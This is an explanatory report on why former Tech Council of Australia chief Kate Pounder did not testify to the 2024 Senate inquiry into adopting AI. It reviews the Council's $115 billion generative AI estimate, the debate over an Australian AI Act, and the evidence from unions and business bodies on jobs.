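# Kate Pounder, the Tech Council of Australia and the 2024 Senate inquiry into adopting AI

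## Who gave evidence to the committee, and why Pounder is not on the list

Kate Pounder was the founding chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, which represents the country's technology companies to government, from mid-2021 until 2 February 2024. The official record of the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which inquired into the uptake of AI in Australia during 2024, contains no testimony by her. This is mostly because she had left her job more than seven weeks before the Senate created the committee on 26 March 2024. Two of her former colleagues, acting chief executive Ryan Black and policy manager Erika Ly, gave evidence for the Tech Council on 21 May.

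### The witness list and the submissions

Appendix 2 of the committee's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), lists the names and job titles of the people who spoke at its public hearings, by day and organisation. Pounder is not listed. The Tech Council appears once, as the last entry for the Sydney hearing of 21 May, with Black and Ly as its only witnesses.

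Pounder was not among the ten people, most of them academics, who gave evidence to the committee in a private capacity. She could in principle have done so, and had said on resigning that she hoped to go on championing the industry "in a personal capacity".

The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists the written evidence, including 245 numbered submissions. None is in Pounder's name, but number 74 is from the Tech Council. The appendix also lists 59 sets of answers to questions on notice, which witnesses answer in writing after the hearing. One set is the Tech Council's reply to Senator David Shoebridge, which the committee received on 19 June 2024. Witnesses also tabled seven documents, none of them Pounder's.

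The lists show that Pounder did not testify in public or make a submission under her own name, but they do have gaps. Nine submissions are listed as "Name Withheld" (numbers 7 and 222 to 229) and one as "Confidential" (number 245). Any of the ten could in theory be hers, though no report of her departure mentions a plan to write one. The witness list would not include anyone who spoke at a private session, but the committee mentions no such session in its account of how it ran the inquiry. Neither list would show whether she gave anyone informal advice. These possibilities are remote, and there is no evidence for any of them.

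Pounder could easily be mistaken for a witness because she testified to a different group of senators. In July 2023, while she still ran the Tech Council, she appeared at a Sydney hearing of an inquiry into international digital platforms, chaired by the Liberal senator Andrew Bragg. *Chapter 10* of that inquiry's report, published by the Parliament of Australia, quotes her on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as a possible model for Australia. The report also covered AI, which makes the two inquiries easier to confuse.

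*Chapter 1* (2024) of the AI committee's final report dates the committee's interim report to 10 October 2023. The year is evidently a misprint for 2024, since the Senate had not yet created the committee in October 2023. Pounder's tenure did not overlap with the committee's existence, but the misprint implies that it did, because she was in office on the printed date.

The New South Wales parliament ran a separate AI inquiry, and Pounder was not a Tech Council witness there either. The NSW Parliament's *Hearing Schedule* (2024) lists Ben Rice, head of policy advocacy, and Ly for 8 March 2024, five weeks after Pounder's last day.

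### Pounder's time at the Tech Council

The Tech Council is a peak body, the Australian term for an association that speaks for a whole industry. Alex McCauley established it in mid-2021 to replace StartupAus, an advocacy group for start-ups. According to *Technology Council of Australia names Kate Pounder as inaugural CEO* (2021), its founders wanted the industry to grow to almost $250 billion over the following decade, and employment in the sector to rise from about 860,000 to more than a million by 2025.

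Pounder came to the job from policy and consulting. According to a short biography in the Australian Technology Network of Universities' *Our members*, she had been a partner in AlphaBeta, an analytics start-up that Accenture later bought, and a consultant at McKinsey. She had also spent 15 years working on technology and communications policy for the federal government, the broadcaster Network Ten and the Australian Industry Group, an employers' association.

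Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that the Tech Council had more than 160 members by the time Pounder resigned. They included the software company Atlassian, the payments firm Afterpay and the design platform Canva, and founders of all three sat on the board, chaired by Robyn Denholm. Some members build or sell AI, which is relevant to anything the Tech Council has said about AI regulation. A later Information Age article, *Tech Council nabs LaunchVic boss Kate Cornick as new CEO*, also names Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as members.

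Pounder had influence in Canberra, though the successes that reporters credited to her were mostly about jobs and skills. In *Tech Council chief Kate Pounder steps down*, Brandon How cited the target of 1.2 million technology jobs by 2030, which the Labor party adopted before it won the 2022 election, and a new visa for highly skilled workers, which made it easier for people earning $135,000 or more to live and work in Australia. Ed Husic, who was then the minister for industry and science and responsible for AI policy, called her role in the jobs target "influential".

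Pounder announced her resignation on Monday 22 January 2024, the date on Mi3's *Tech Council CEO Kate Pounder steps down, search for successor underway* (2024). She said she was leaving because of a family health matter, which meant travelling less and staying in Canberra. None of the coverage connects her decision with AI policy or with the inquiry, which the Senate had not yet agreed to hold.

Black, previously the head of public policy, became acting chief executive after 2 February and still held that role when he appeared before the senators in May. His permanent successor was Damian Kassabgi, a former executive at Afterpay and Uber. iTnews reported in *Former Afterpay, Uber exec lands at the TCA* that Kassabgi was expected to start in mid-June. He was in office by early July, when SmartCompany's Tegan Jones covered a Tech Council event at Parliament House with him as chief executive.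 The Tech Council therefore dealt with the committee almost entirely while it had no permanent chief executive, though its written answers of 19 June may date from Kassabgi's first days.

### The committee and its remit

A select committee is one that a house of parliament sets up for a single inquiry. Earlier in March 2024, before the Senate created this one, the Queensland senator James McGrath, of the opposition Coalition, had moved for a joint committee on AI with members from both houses. In a media release, *Labor Greens reject inquiry into Artificial Intelligence*, he complained that Labor and the Greens had voted the motion down. He then became a member of the Senate committee.

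Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator from New South Wales, chaired it, with Shoebridge of the Greens as deputy. The other seats went to McGrath, to Linda Reynolds of the Liberal party, to the independent David Pocock and to a second Labor senator. Fatima Payman held the second Labor seat until 4 July 2024 and Lisa Darmanin held it afterwards. Varun Ghosh, also Labor, took part as a participating member. That made two Labor senators, two from the Coalition, one Green and one independent, so no party had a majority. (The printed report has Reynolds down as Labor. The committee's web page, *Members*, has her party right.)

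The Senate asked the committee to report on "the opportunities and impacts for Australia" of the uptake of AI, under seven heads:

- recent trends, in particular in generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code in response to prompts
- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error
- approaches to reducing those risks in other countries
- ways of adopting AI that benefit citizens, the environment or economic growth
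- the chances of building a responsible AI industry in Australia
- threats to democracy and to trust in institutions
- the environmental impact of the technology

None of these explicitly covers whether Australia should pass a law on AI. The committee reached that question by considering the risks and the foreign examples, and covered regulation in the first substantive chapter of its report.

The Parliament of Australia (2024) called for written submissions by 10 May, about six weeks after the Senate's vote. The committee's report was originally due by 19 September, but two days before then the Senate extended the deadline to 26 November so that the senators could consider any effect of generative AI on the US election. The committee held six days of hearings.

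| Hearing in 2024 | Place | Some of the witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Canberra | CSIRO (the national science agency), the Chief Scientist, the Australian Electoral Commission |
| 21 May | Sydney | ASIC (the corporate regulator), the Human Technology Institute, the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the Tech Council |
| 16 July | Canberra | The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, Adobe, the Law Council of Australia |
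| 17 July | Canberra | Atlassian, several smaller AI companies, the Australian Medical Association |
| 16 August | Canberra | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Good Ancestors Policy, government departments |
| 11 September | Canberra | Meta |

Other industry groups and companies also gave evidence. The Australian Information Industry Association appeared in Sydney on the same day as the Tech Council, and Atlassian, although a Tech Council member, appeared separately in July. OpenAI sent a written submission. Where the committee's conclusions match or reject something the Tech Council wanted, other witnesses had often had the chance to argue the same point. This limits how much of the outcome can be credited to the Tech Council, let alone to its former chief executive.

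### The government's own consultation

The government began work on AI rules well before the inquiry and continued while the senators took evidence. In June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The department said Australians were adopting AI slowly compared with other countries, and attributed this partly to low public trust. It asked how far existing law already protected people, and listed consumer, corporate, criminal, online safety, administrative, copyright, intellectual property and privacy law as possible sources of protection. Pounder was in office throughout this first stage.

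The government's interim response followed in January 2024, the month Pounder resigned, and set out a plan for mandatory guardrails. These would impose duties such as testing, transparency and accountability on the companies that develop AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. Pounder supported the plan, according to iTnews' *The Tech Council of Australia CEO steps down*.

The government intended these duties only for high-risk AI, meaning systems or uses whose possible harm is serious enough to call for binding rules. This is part of a wider approach called risk-based regulation, in which duties increase with risk and low-risk uses stay largely free of them. In a hypothetical example, a program that recommends films would face few duties or none, while one that screens job applicants might have to pass tests before use, and its operator might have to tell applicants about it.

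Deciding where high risk begins is the hard part. A legislator can set general principles, such as avoiding harm to people's health or rights, and leave regulators and courts to apply them. Principles cover unforeseen uses better, but a company may not know in advance whether the rules apply to its product. A list of named uses gives companies more certainty but goes out of date sooner.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit badly into either scheme because people can put them to many uses, including some that the developers never intended. The same model might draft a birthday message and help to assess an insurance claim. If risk depends on use, the model has no single level of risk, and lawmakers have to decide whether to put duties on the developer anyway.

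In September 2024 the government took the next step with two documents. One was the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which organisations could follow without any legal duty to do so. The other was a proposals paper, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, in which the government offered three ways of making the guardrails binding:

- **Option 1** was to adapt existing laws, so that the duties would sit inside the regimes that already govern each field.
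- **Option 2** was to pass framework legislation together with amendments to other laws. The framework would set out the guardrails once, and the amended laws would put them into effect.
- **Option 3** was to pass a new AI law for the whole economy.

All three options could contain the same guardrails, but they differ in which laws would contain the duties and how much new law Parliament would have to write. Option 1 changes existing arrangements least, but it depends on amending many laws consistently, and some uses of AI may fall in the gaps between them. Option 3 deals with that problem most directly, but it requires a new statute that would overlap with rules businesses already follow. The committee supported Option 3 in November.

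The proposals paper came out in early September, after five of the six hearing days. Only Meta appeared after that, on 11 September. Black and Ly had given evidence more than three months before the paper came out, so their comments on regulation were about the January plan and the general idea of guardrails. The government had not yet published the three options.

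## What Pounder argued about AI as head of the Tech Council

Pounder argued publicly that generative AI could lift Australia's weak productivity growth, and that Australia could control most of the risks with its existing laws and regulators. Few of her own words on this are on record, and they come mostly from press statements and interviews from June 2023 to January 2024. The numbers and the detailed legal argument come from documents the Tech Council issued while she was chief executive. She was responsible for those documents, though colleagues may have written much of them.

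### Pounder's own words

When the federal discussion paper came out in June 2023, Pounder said in a Tech Council of Australia statement that AI could help with "sluggish productivity growth", medical treatment and cyber security. She added that it had to be "safe, trusted and responsible" to be a net gain for the country. In an iTnews interview, *What gaps need to be addressed for AI regulation*, she said Australia was not starting from scratch, since it already had privacy, copyright and consumer law, and that developers and users needed reminding that those laws existed.

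In July, Microsoft announced a joint report with the Tech Council in *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia's economy by 2030*. In the announcement, Pounder said the economy needed "a productivity shot in the arm" and that technologies like generative AI would be a big part of the solution. She gave her evidence to the Senate's digital platforms inquiry the same month.

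The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024, five days before Pounder announced her resignation. She gave her fullest quoted reaction to SmartCompany. She supported the planned voluntary standards and thought it "pretty sensible" to treat AI in accounting software differently from AI in a medical device or a car. She wanted health experts to help set the tests for medical products, because regulators in such fields had decades of experience with new technology. She also asked for industry expertise on the government's advisory group and for an AI investment plan.

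In iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*, Pounder called the government's approach "the best way to balance innovation" with safety. That approach included possible mandatory guardrails, so she accepted binding duties in some form. In the remarks quoted, she didn't say what kind of law should contain them. SmartCompany's reporter understood her to suggest that new laws might be unnecessary where existing ones worked. The Tech Council took a much firmer position in its documents.

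### The $115 billion estimate

The figure of $115 billion a year comes from *Australia's Generative AI opportunity*, a report the Tech Council of Australia produced with Microsoft in July 2023. It is the top of a range that starts at $45 billion. According to SBS's *How AI tools could add $115 billion a year to Australia's economy*, the consultancy Accenture prepared the research. Accenture had earlier bought AlphaBeta, Pounder's old firm, and one input to the model was a wage premium from AlphaBeta's 2016 work. Microsoft sells generative AI, and its launch announcement does not name who paid for the study. In March 2024 the Tech Council confirmed to the New South Wales inquiry that nobody had peer reviewed the study.

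The modellers used a US database of the tasks in each occupation to assess which ones GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, could take over. They rated a language task as having high potential for automation if it was routine, required no dealing with other people, and was not reserved for humans by law or social convention. They classed language tasks that failed any of these tests as work that AI could assist. On average, each group accounted for 22% of working hours, which gives the 44% that Microsoft publicised.

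They then estimated how much of the time saved would go into other useful work. Their formula for the rise in output per hour is *xt* ÷ (1 − *x*(1 − *t*)), where *x* is the share of a worker's hours that AI automates and *t* is the share of those hours that moves to other tasks. In their example, AI automates 10% of the hours and 90% of that time moves to other tasks, so output per hour rises by about 9%. For the economy as a whole, they put *t* at 93%. They valued AI-assisted hours at a 20% wage premium to represent better work. For new products, they used Australia's 2.3% share of the world's billion-dollar start-ups as a guide to its share of the AI software market.

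Adoption speed determines where in the range the result falls. The modellers fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet in Australia, then made three guesses about how far along that curve generative AI would be at the end of 2023.

| Scenario | Equivalent year for the internet | Adoption in 2030 | Productivity | Quality | New products | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1987 | 13% | $30bn | $10bn | $5bn | $45bn |
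| Medium | 1990 | 21% | $55bn | $15bn | $5bn | $75bn |
| Fast | 1993 | 33% | $80bn | $25bn | $10bn | $115bn |

Adoption here means the share of suitable working hours in which businesses use the technology. All three scenarios work out to about $3.5 billion per percentage point of adoption, so nearly all of the difference between $45 billion and $115 billion comes from a guess about timing. Starting three years earlier on the internet's adoption curve lowers the estimate by $30–40 billion. The curve also levels off at 100% adoption, although the modellers expected the final level to be much lower. With a 60% ceiling and the same timing, the fast scenario would reach about 20% adoption in 2030 and be worth roughly $70 billion.

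The published total does not follow from the published averages. Automating 22% of hours at 33% adoption affects about 7% of all hours, which the formula converts to a productivity gain of nearly 7%. The Tech Council equated $115 billion with 5% of the economy, which implies an economy of about $2.3 trillion, so the gain should be around $155 billion, but the report gives $80 billion. The modellers added up the gains one occupation at a time, which could explain some or all of the gap.

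The 2% to 5% range is the increase in the size of the economy in 2030, though SBS described it as an uplift in economic growth. Spread over seven years, a 5% increase adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, and a 2% increase adds about 0.3.

The modellers offered the scenarios as a guide, not a definitive forecast.

By October the Tech Council had dropped that caution. In *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), its submission to the state parliament, it wrote that generative AI "is forecast" to add $45–115 billion a year. The model can be used to estimate how the gains would grow with adoption if its other assumptions held, but not how likely fast adoption is. Its published steps don't deduct the cost of software or retraining. The model also doesn't include regulation as a variable, so the $115 billion doesn't measure what an AI law would cost.

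The modellers' assumption that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as GPT-4 has already proved wrong. By December 2025 the retailer Coles was using tools powered by GPT-5, according to a press release among emails published by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). More capable models can take on more tasks, so the 44% figure looks too low.

The evidence on use is less encouraging for the fast scenario. Capital Brief reported that OpenAI's economic blueprint for Australia, released in mid-2025, cited research predicting a gain of $115 billion a year by 2030. The amount and date match the 2023 estimate, but that alone does not prove it was the source. Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, criticised the claim in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025). He cited studies in which about 40% of US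 adults used generative AI, but for less than 5% of work hours and with a labour productivity gain of less than 1%.

Those figures are American, so they are only a rough check. In the slow scenario, AI would be involved in about 6% of all Australian working hours by 2030 (13% of 44%), and the productivity part of the gain would be worth about 1.3% of the economy. The US was a little short of that with five years to go. This fits the slow scenario and perhaps the medium one, but gives no particular reason to expect the fast one.

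The Australian evidence from 2025 is mostly about access to AI tools. According to the department's summary of OpenAI's blueprint, the country's problems included slow adoption by businesses and a workforce poorly prepared for AI. By December the Commonwealth Bank had given ChatGPT to many of its 48,000 staff, according to OpenAI's press release. Neither document measures AI's effect on Australian productivity.

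### Jobs and skills

The target of 1.2 million technology jobs by 2030 was for the total size of the technology workforce. It predates the boom in generative AI and is not an estimate of the jobs AI would create. In the New South Wales submission, the Tech Council said the sector employed over 935,000 people and that another 600,000 would have to enter it to meet the target. Meeting the target would add only about 265,000 jobs, so most of the entrants would presumably replace people who leave.

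The Tech Council wanted to find workers through training, digital apprenticeships and migration. The migration measures included the new visa for highly skilled workers, which How calls the "Skills in Demand" visa. This visa addresses a shortage of experienced staff but does little for someone whose job AI might replace.

On that second problem, the Tech Council argued that technology had historically increased overall employment, and that AI would replace tasks more often than whole jobs. In the July modelling, 85% of workers would have less than a third of their hours exposed to automation, even at full adoption. The modellers assumed that 7% of automated hours would not move to other work. They left those hours out of the productivity gains but did not subtract the wages that the affected workers might lose. They also made the full benefits conditional on steady overall employment, so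 the $115 billion figure is not evidence that employment will hold up.

In their scenarios to 2030, automation would affect about one hour of the typical worker's week. That estimate assumes AI stays at about the level of GPT-4, so it may be too low. It comes from a model of how AI could affect jobs, not from data on what employers have done.

### The case against an AI Act

In its submission to the 2023 federal consultation, the Tech Council accepted that new "guardrails and regulations" were necessary but opposed an AI-specific law like the European Union's AI Act. According to InnovationAus' *Tech Council balks at EU-style AI Act*, it warned of an exodus of AI capability and investment if Australia brought in technology-specific rules and tightened copyright.

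In its New South Wales submission of October 2023, the Tech Council called it a myth that AI was unregulated in Australia. Privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination, workplace safety and copyright law already applied to AI, as did directors' duties. Specialist regulators covered many of the riskier products, and the medicines regulator had already issued guidance on software used as a medical device.

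The Tech Council mainly compared AI to manufacturing. Factories make products as different as food and medical equipment, and Australia has never tried to govern them all with one "manufacturing" Act. The Tech Council expected AI to be just as varied, so it wanted existing regulators to stay responsible for AI in the fields they knew. It also opposed a single AI regulator, arguing that this would concentrate expertise in one place and discourage other agencies from building their own. Instead it proposed an expert body to advise and coordinate the existing regulators, as in the UK.

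The Tech Council conceded that regulators had not made clear how existing laws applied to AI, that Australia had no model for coordinating AI policy, and that it was unclear who was responsible when one company built a system and another used it. It also conceded that privacy and copyright law were out of date. But it warned, without quantifying the risk, that more restrictive copyright rules could drive investment out of the state, so it evidently did not want modernisation to mean tighter limits on AI developers.

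### The reply from supporters of a new law

The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, reached the opposite conclusion about an AI Act. In its submission to the federal consultation, it recommended an Australian AI Act, an AI commissioner and an analysis of gaps in existing law, though it still treated technology-neutral law as the default (Human Technology Institute, 2023). The Tech Council had used the institute's classification of AI risks in its own submission, so the two largely agreed about the risks.

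The gaps that the Tech Council admitted are a good argument for such an Act. A medicines regulator can examine a diagnostic tool, but it is poorly placed to impose duties on the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, which banks and schools may also use. If every regulator deals with that developer separately, they could treat it inconsistently, which the Tech Council wanted to avoid. The manufacturing analogy is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. Australia has no manufacturing Act, but the Tech Council itself noted that the competition and consumer regulator oversees product safety, which covers many kinds of goods.

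The government accepted part of this argument in January 2024. It found, in a passage quoted by SmartCompany, that current regulation did not sufficiently address the risks of AI, and it singled out high-risk uses and frontier models (the most capable ones). The Human Technology Institute (2024) welcomed this as recognition that existing laws were inadequate. The government was still considering both amendments and a new law.

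Opposition to an AI Act also came from outside the technology industry. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, the Law Council of Australia, the legal profession's national body, advised against a comprehensive Act. It supported a precautionary approach, with new targeted legislation where existing law fell short. The main disagreement was over whether Parliament could close the gaps one law at a time. The Tech Council argued reasonably that many risks depend on context, but its case was weaker for general-purpose models, where one developer's decisions affect many contexts at once.

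### What she has said since leaving

Pounder's later statements on AI come from her work for OpenAI, which hired her as its Australian policy liaison in mid-2025. In Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Australian lobbying machine takes shape with Kate Pounder hire*, she said that a company so important to generative AI should contribute to policy reviews, and that Australian decision makers should be able to "question them directly". Andrew Charlton, then the assistant minister for the digital economy, had built AlphaBeta with her.

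The emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources show Pounder dealing with ministers' offices from August to December 2025. In October she sent one of these offices a brief on OpenAI's plans to identify users under 18 and give parents more control over ChatGPT. On 1 December an adviser to Industry Minister Tim Ayres sent her the government's National AI Plan under embargo, the day before its release. She also helped organise the launch of OpenAI's Australian programme that week.

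Pounder was representing a company in these emails, so they are weak evidence of her personal views. In the legible ones, she does not comment on whether Australia needs an AI Act. OpenAI appointed Brent Thomas to lead its policy work in Australia and New Zealand in March 2026, according to IT Brief Australia's *OpenAI hires Brent Thomas to lead public policy in ANZ* (2026).

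## What the Tech Council told the senators in 2024

The Tech Council's evidence to the committee repeated Pounder's argument that AI would bring Australia large economic benefits. It is less clear how far the evidence repeated the case against an AI Act. In the final report's two chapters on industry and work, the committee cited the Tech Council only four times, twice on the benefits of AI, once on the strengths of Australian technology companies and once on transparency. None of these citations concerns existing law, an AI Act, job losses or training.

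### The written submission

In chapter 3 of the Parliament of Australia's final report, *Developing the AI industry in Australia*, the committee quoted the Tech Council's description of AI as "one of the most transformative technologies of our time". The Tech Council made the same argument as Pounder, with more examples. It expected economic, social, environmental and strategic benefits, and named education, manufacturing, agriculture, finance, professional services, telecommunications and public transport among the sectors that would gain. It also pointed to the use of AI in astronomy, biology and ecology.

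The Tech Council also said that Australia was globally competitive in enterprise software, financial technology, quantum computing and biotechnology. This list matters more for policy than the general praise because it suggests where public money might go. The committee placed it just before the Productivity Commission's view that Australia should build specialised models and applications and leave general-purpose models to others. The list is consistent with that view, though it isn't an argument for it.

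These passages all come from pages 2 and 3 of the submission. Lobby groups usually explain why a subject matters before making their requests, so the quotations are probably a poor guide to what the Tech Council wanted the senators to do.

Readers who look up the quotations may also open the wrong document, because two footnotes in chapter 3 cite the Tech Council's evidence as Submission 37. A third correctly cites it as Submission 74. The official list, Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information*, gives 37 to the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a general business lobby, as does another footnote in the same chapter. The committee named the Tech Council in the text where both incorrect footnotes appear, so the mistake is almost certainly in the number and not in the attribution.

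### How the $115 billion figure reached the committee

The Tech Council was still using its $115 billion estimate in the weeks before the hearing. Its press release of 19 April quoted Black as saying that generative AI had "the potential to add up to" that amount each year by 2030 (Tech Council of Australia, 2024). This wording was more careful than the "is forecast" of October 2023, but Black gave only the top of the range.

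In chapter 4 of its report, *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers* (Parliament of Australia), the committee took the figure from sources other than the Tech Council. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, cited "one estimate" of up to $115 billion by 2030, or 5% of GDP. The amount, date and percentage all match the Tech Council's study. Steven Worrall of Microsoft told the senators in August that "forecasts predict" the same number.

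A reader of chapter 4 could easily mistake these for two independent sources. Microsoft had co-produced the 2023 study, and the Productivity Commission was repeating an existing estimate. The Commission warned that a robust estimate was difficult because uptake and the technology were both changing quickly. It also described the whole $115 billion as productivity gains, although the modellers had attributed $35 billion of it to better quality and new products.

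### The hearing of 21 May

The Committee Hansard, the official transcript, records what the senators asked Black and Ly and how they replied. In chapters 3 and 4, the committee quoted union officials, an academic and staff of the think tank Per Capita from that day's transcript, but not Black or Ly, so their exchanges with the senators can't be reconstructed from those chapters.

Black's April statement is the closest evidence of his views at the time. He said that awareness of AI would have to come with "greater regulatory certainty" and a clear national plan for building Australia's AI capabilities, and he saw the 2024 federal budget as a chance to continue that work. The press release accompanied a survey in which more than 61% of technology leaders chose incentives for adoption or investment as the change that would most help the sector grow in 2024. This suggests that the Tech Council's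 members cared at least as much about money as about regulation. Black did not say what kind of law would provide the regulatory certainty he wanted, which could come from clear guidance on existing law or from a well-drafted AI Act.

### The answers to Senator Shoebridge

Most of the written answers listed in Parliament of Australia's *Additional Documents* have specific titles, such as "Open-source models" or "Regulating deepfakes". The Tech Council's set is titled "Various", so Shoebridge presumably asked about several subjects.

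At least one answer dealt with transparency, meaning how far outsiders can see the data and logic behind an AI system's output. The Tech Council called transparency "a key principle at the highest levels of international governance" and for industry. The committee used this sentence twice, in Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia* to introduce transparency as a general problem, and again in chapter 4 in the discussion of health care.

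The sentence commits the Tech Council to very little, because a company can accept transparency as a principle and still oppose a legal duty to publish its training data. The committee complained that Amazon, Google and Meta had given largely opaque answers about how they used their customers' data. Google is a Tech Council member, so at least one company the Tech Council represents fell short of the principle it endorsed.

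### What had changed since Pounder

| Position while Pounder was in office | Tech Council in April to June 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI can raise Australia's weak productivity growth | Repeated, with a wider range of benefits |
| Generative AI could add $45–115 billion a year by 2030 | Repeated by Black, with only the higher figure |
| Australia needs an AI investment plan | Repeated as a call for a national plan for AI capability |
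| AI must be "safe, trusted and responsible" | Made more specific, with transparency as a key principle |
| Existing laws and regulators can deal with most risks, without an AI Act | Absent from the evidence cited in chapters 3 and 4; Black asked for regulatory certainty |
| Tighter copyright rules could drive investment away | Absent from those chapters, although chapter 4 covers copyright at length |
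| AI will replace tasks more often than whole jobs | Absent from those chapters |

Nothing here indicates that the Tech Council reversed any of Pounder's positions. The last three rows don't show that it dropped any either, because the committee chose what to cite. On jobs, for example, the committee cited the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry for much the same argument that the Tech Council had made in 2023.

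### Where the business bodies differed

The Australian Information Industry Association, which also appeared on 21 May, gave much more detail on regulation in its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It said it supported AI regulation but wanted rapid adoption and investment to be the priority. It accepted the government's planned guardrails in principle, provided they referred directly to international technical standards. It considered Australia's existing laws "reasonably exhaustive" and wanted Parliament to update them where they fell short, starting with privacy.

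The association was blunter about the public mood than Pounder had been. It argued that "technophobia" was driving the proposals for regulation. It said a prominent national broadcaster had published four stories based on fear of AI for every one about its benefits since the start of 2024, but didn't explain how it had classified the stories. It also conceded that badly run government projects had made public fears worse, which suggests some of the distrust was reasonable.

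The Tech Council objected to parts of the European Union's AI Act. It said the Act's definition of AI was so broad that, read alone, it could cover a spreadsheet's sum function. The association acknowledged that an explanatory passage in the Act was meant to exclude such software, but thought the boundary was still unclear. It also objected to the Act's treatment of a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. It said that smaller models could also be biased or wrong, and that more efficient training would make the threshold obsolete.

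These are good reasons not to copy the European text, but weaker arguments against any Australian AI Act. Parliament could write a narrower definition or let a regulator revise the threshold. The association itself named some high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, recruitment and the targeting of job advertisements. Lawmakers could put such a list in a new Act or in amendments to existing ones.

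Companies also disagreed about liability. The Tech Council objected to European reforms under which a court could presume that a complex product was defective, or that a defect had caused the damage. It feared more lawsuits and less innovation. But Michael Gately, who runs the Australian AI company Trellis Data, told the senators in July that AI should be treated like any other manufactured product, with the maker paying compensation if it caused harm. The Tech Council had made the same comparison in 2023 to argue against an AI Act, whereas Gately was arguing that developers should be accountable, which he thought would make technology companies behave better.

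Industry witnesses gave different accounts of how quickly Australia adopts technology. Worrall praised its record as a "rapid adopter", while the association cited a 2022 IBM index that ranked Australia second last of 13 countries in deploying and exploring AI. Both could be right, because Worrall was talking about technology in general, but the association's evidence bears more directly on AI. It also makes the Tech Council's fast adoption scenario, the source of the $115 billion, look less likely.

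The Tech Council's headline figure is unreliable. The council credited the Productivity Commission with an estimate that AI could add $1–4 trillion over the next decade, and compared this with annual GDP of about $1.5 trillion. In its 2023 discussion paper, the government attributed a nearly identical range to the consultancy McKinsey and described it as the cumulative gain from all automation, including AI. Comparing a multi-year total with one year's GDP makes the gain look much larger than it is.

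The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry used another McKinsey estimate, that AI and automation together would add $170–600 billion to GDP by 2030. The Tech Council's figure covers only generative AI, so the two are not comparable. The chamber put more weight on help for business than on new law. Its suggestions included voluntary standards, codes of conduct, research funding, investment in skills and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

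### The Productivity Commission

The Productivity Commission sent the committee its submission on the day that Black and Ly appeared. Its page for the submission, *Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), lists three main points: AI has significant productive potential, regulation should enable rather than stifle adoption, and better access to data would improve the use of AI. The Commission expected AI to help most with shortages of skilled workers and with slow productivity growth in services, which make up about 80% of production and 90% of employment.

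The Productivity Commission took a position close to the Tech Council's. In June 2023 the Tech Council of Australia had asked for any intervention to be "proportionate and risk-based". The Productivity Commission's *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) uses the same two words in its main recommendation, along with a call for strong safeguards. The Commission doesn't represent companies that sell AI, so its support counts for more than another industry submission would.

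The Productivity Commission's view was less helpful to the Tech Council's case for a national plan. The commission thought that businesses would develop and adopt AI largely "without direct government assistance". It wanted the government to concentrate on effective regulation, sharing data safely and setting a good example in its own use of AI.

### The unions on jobs and consultation

Business groups argued that AI would mostly help workers, not replace them. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry cited International Labour Organisation research that found AI could fully automate 2.3% of jobs worldwide and enhance 13%. It also cited a survey in which half of employers expected AI to create jobs. The worldwide averages include many countries with far less office work than Australia, so they probably understate the share of Australian jobs at risk. They also predate more capable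 models.

The unions mostly replied that averages don't show who loses. The Finance Sector Union expected the losses to fall on people with less education and training, and thought they were unlikely to move into the new AI jobs. The Future Skills Organisation, a training body, told the committee that Australia's AI workforce had grown from about 800 in 2014 to over 33,000 in 2023, and cited estimates of up to 200,000 AI jobs by 2030. Reaching 200,000 would take growth of about 29% a year, slower than the 51% a year of the previous nine years. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether any of those jobs will be open to people with a bank clerk's qualifications.

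Bernie Smith of the shop workers' union, who also spoke on 21 May, accepted that AI would displace some workers. He wanted employers to retrain them for other jobs, where possible in the same organisation, before making anyone redundant. The chamber also supported retraining, though employers and unions expected different numbers of people to need it.

They were further apart on who should decide how employers use AI. Joseph Mitchell, assistant secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), told the committee at the same hearing that AI would probably manage staff and allocate work in almost every industry. He said the results would depend on how governments regulated AI and the terms on which employers adopted it. He wanted workers to have clear rights to representation, and to information and negotiation when AI affected their jobs. The Australian Information Industry Association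 advised businesses on board expertise, independent audits and regular training, but did not propose a duty to consult employees before introducing a system.

In its submission, the ACTU cited data showing that workplaces with union representation, works councils or safety committees had fewer health and safety risks after adopting AI. The risks included heavy loads, noise, fumes and long hours. The data are suggestive at best, because workplaces with such bodies may have been safer before they adopted AI, and fumes have no obvious connection with AI.

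Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute gave more direct evidence that day. His institute had studied nursing, retail and the public service, and he described workers in those fields as "invisible bystanders" whom employers did not consult about AI. He argued that this was bad for productivity as well as safety, because the people who do a job know best how to fit a tool to it and are likely to notice first when the tool causes harm.

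Mitchell and several other witnesses suggested workplace health and safety law as a model. That law requires employers to reduce risks and consult their workers, and it applies to every industry. Gately and John Leiseboer of the technology company Quintessence Labs also supported the idea. Extending the law would suit the Tech Council's preference for using existing regimes, but it could give unions a say in decisions that employers had been making alone.

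## How the final report and the government treated the industry's position

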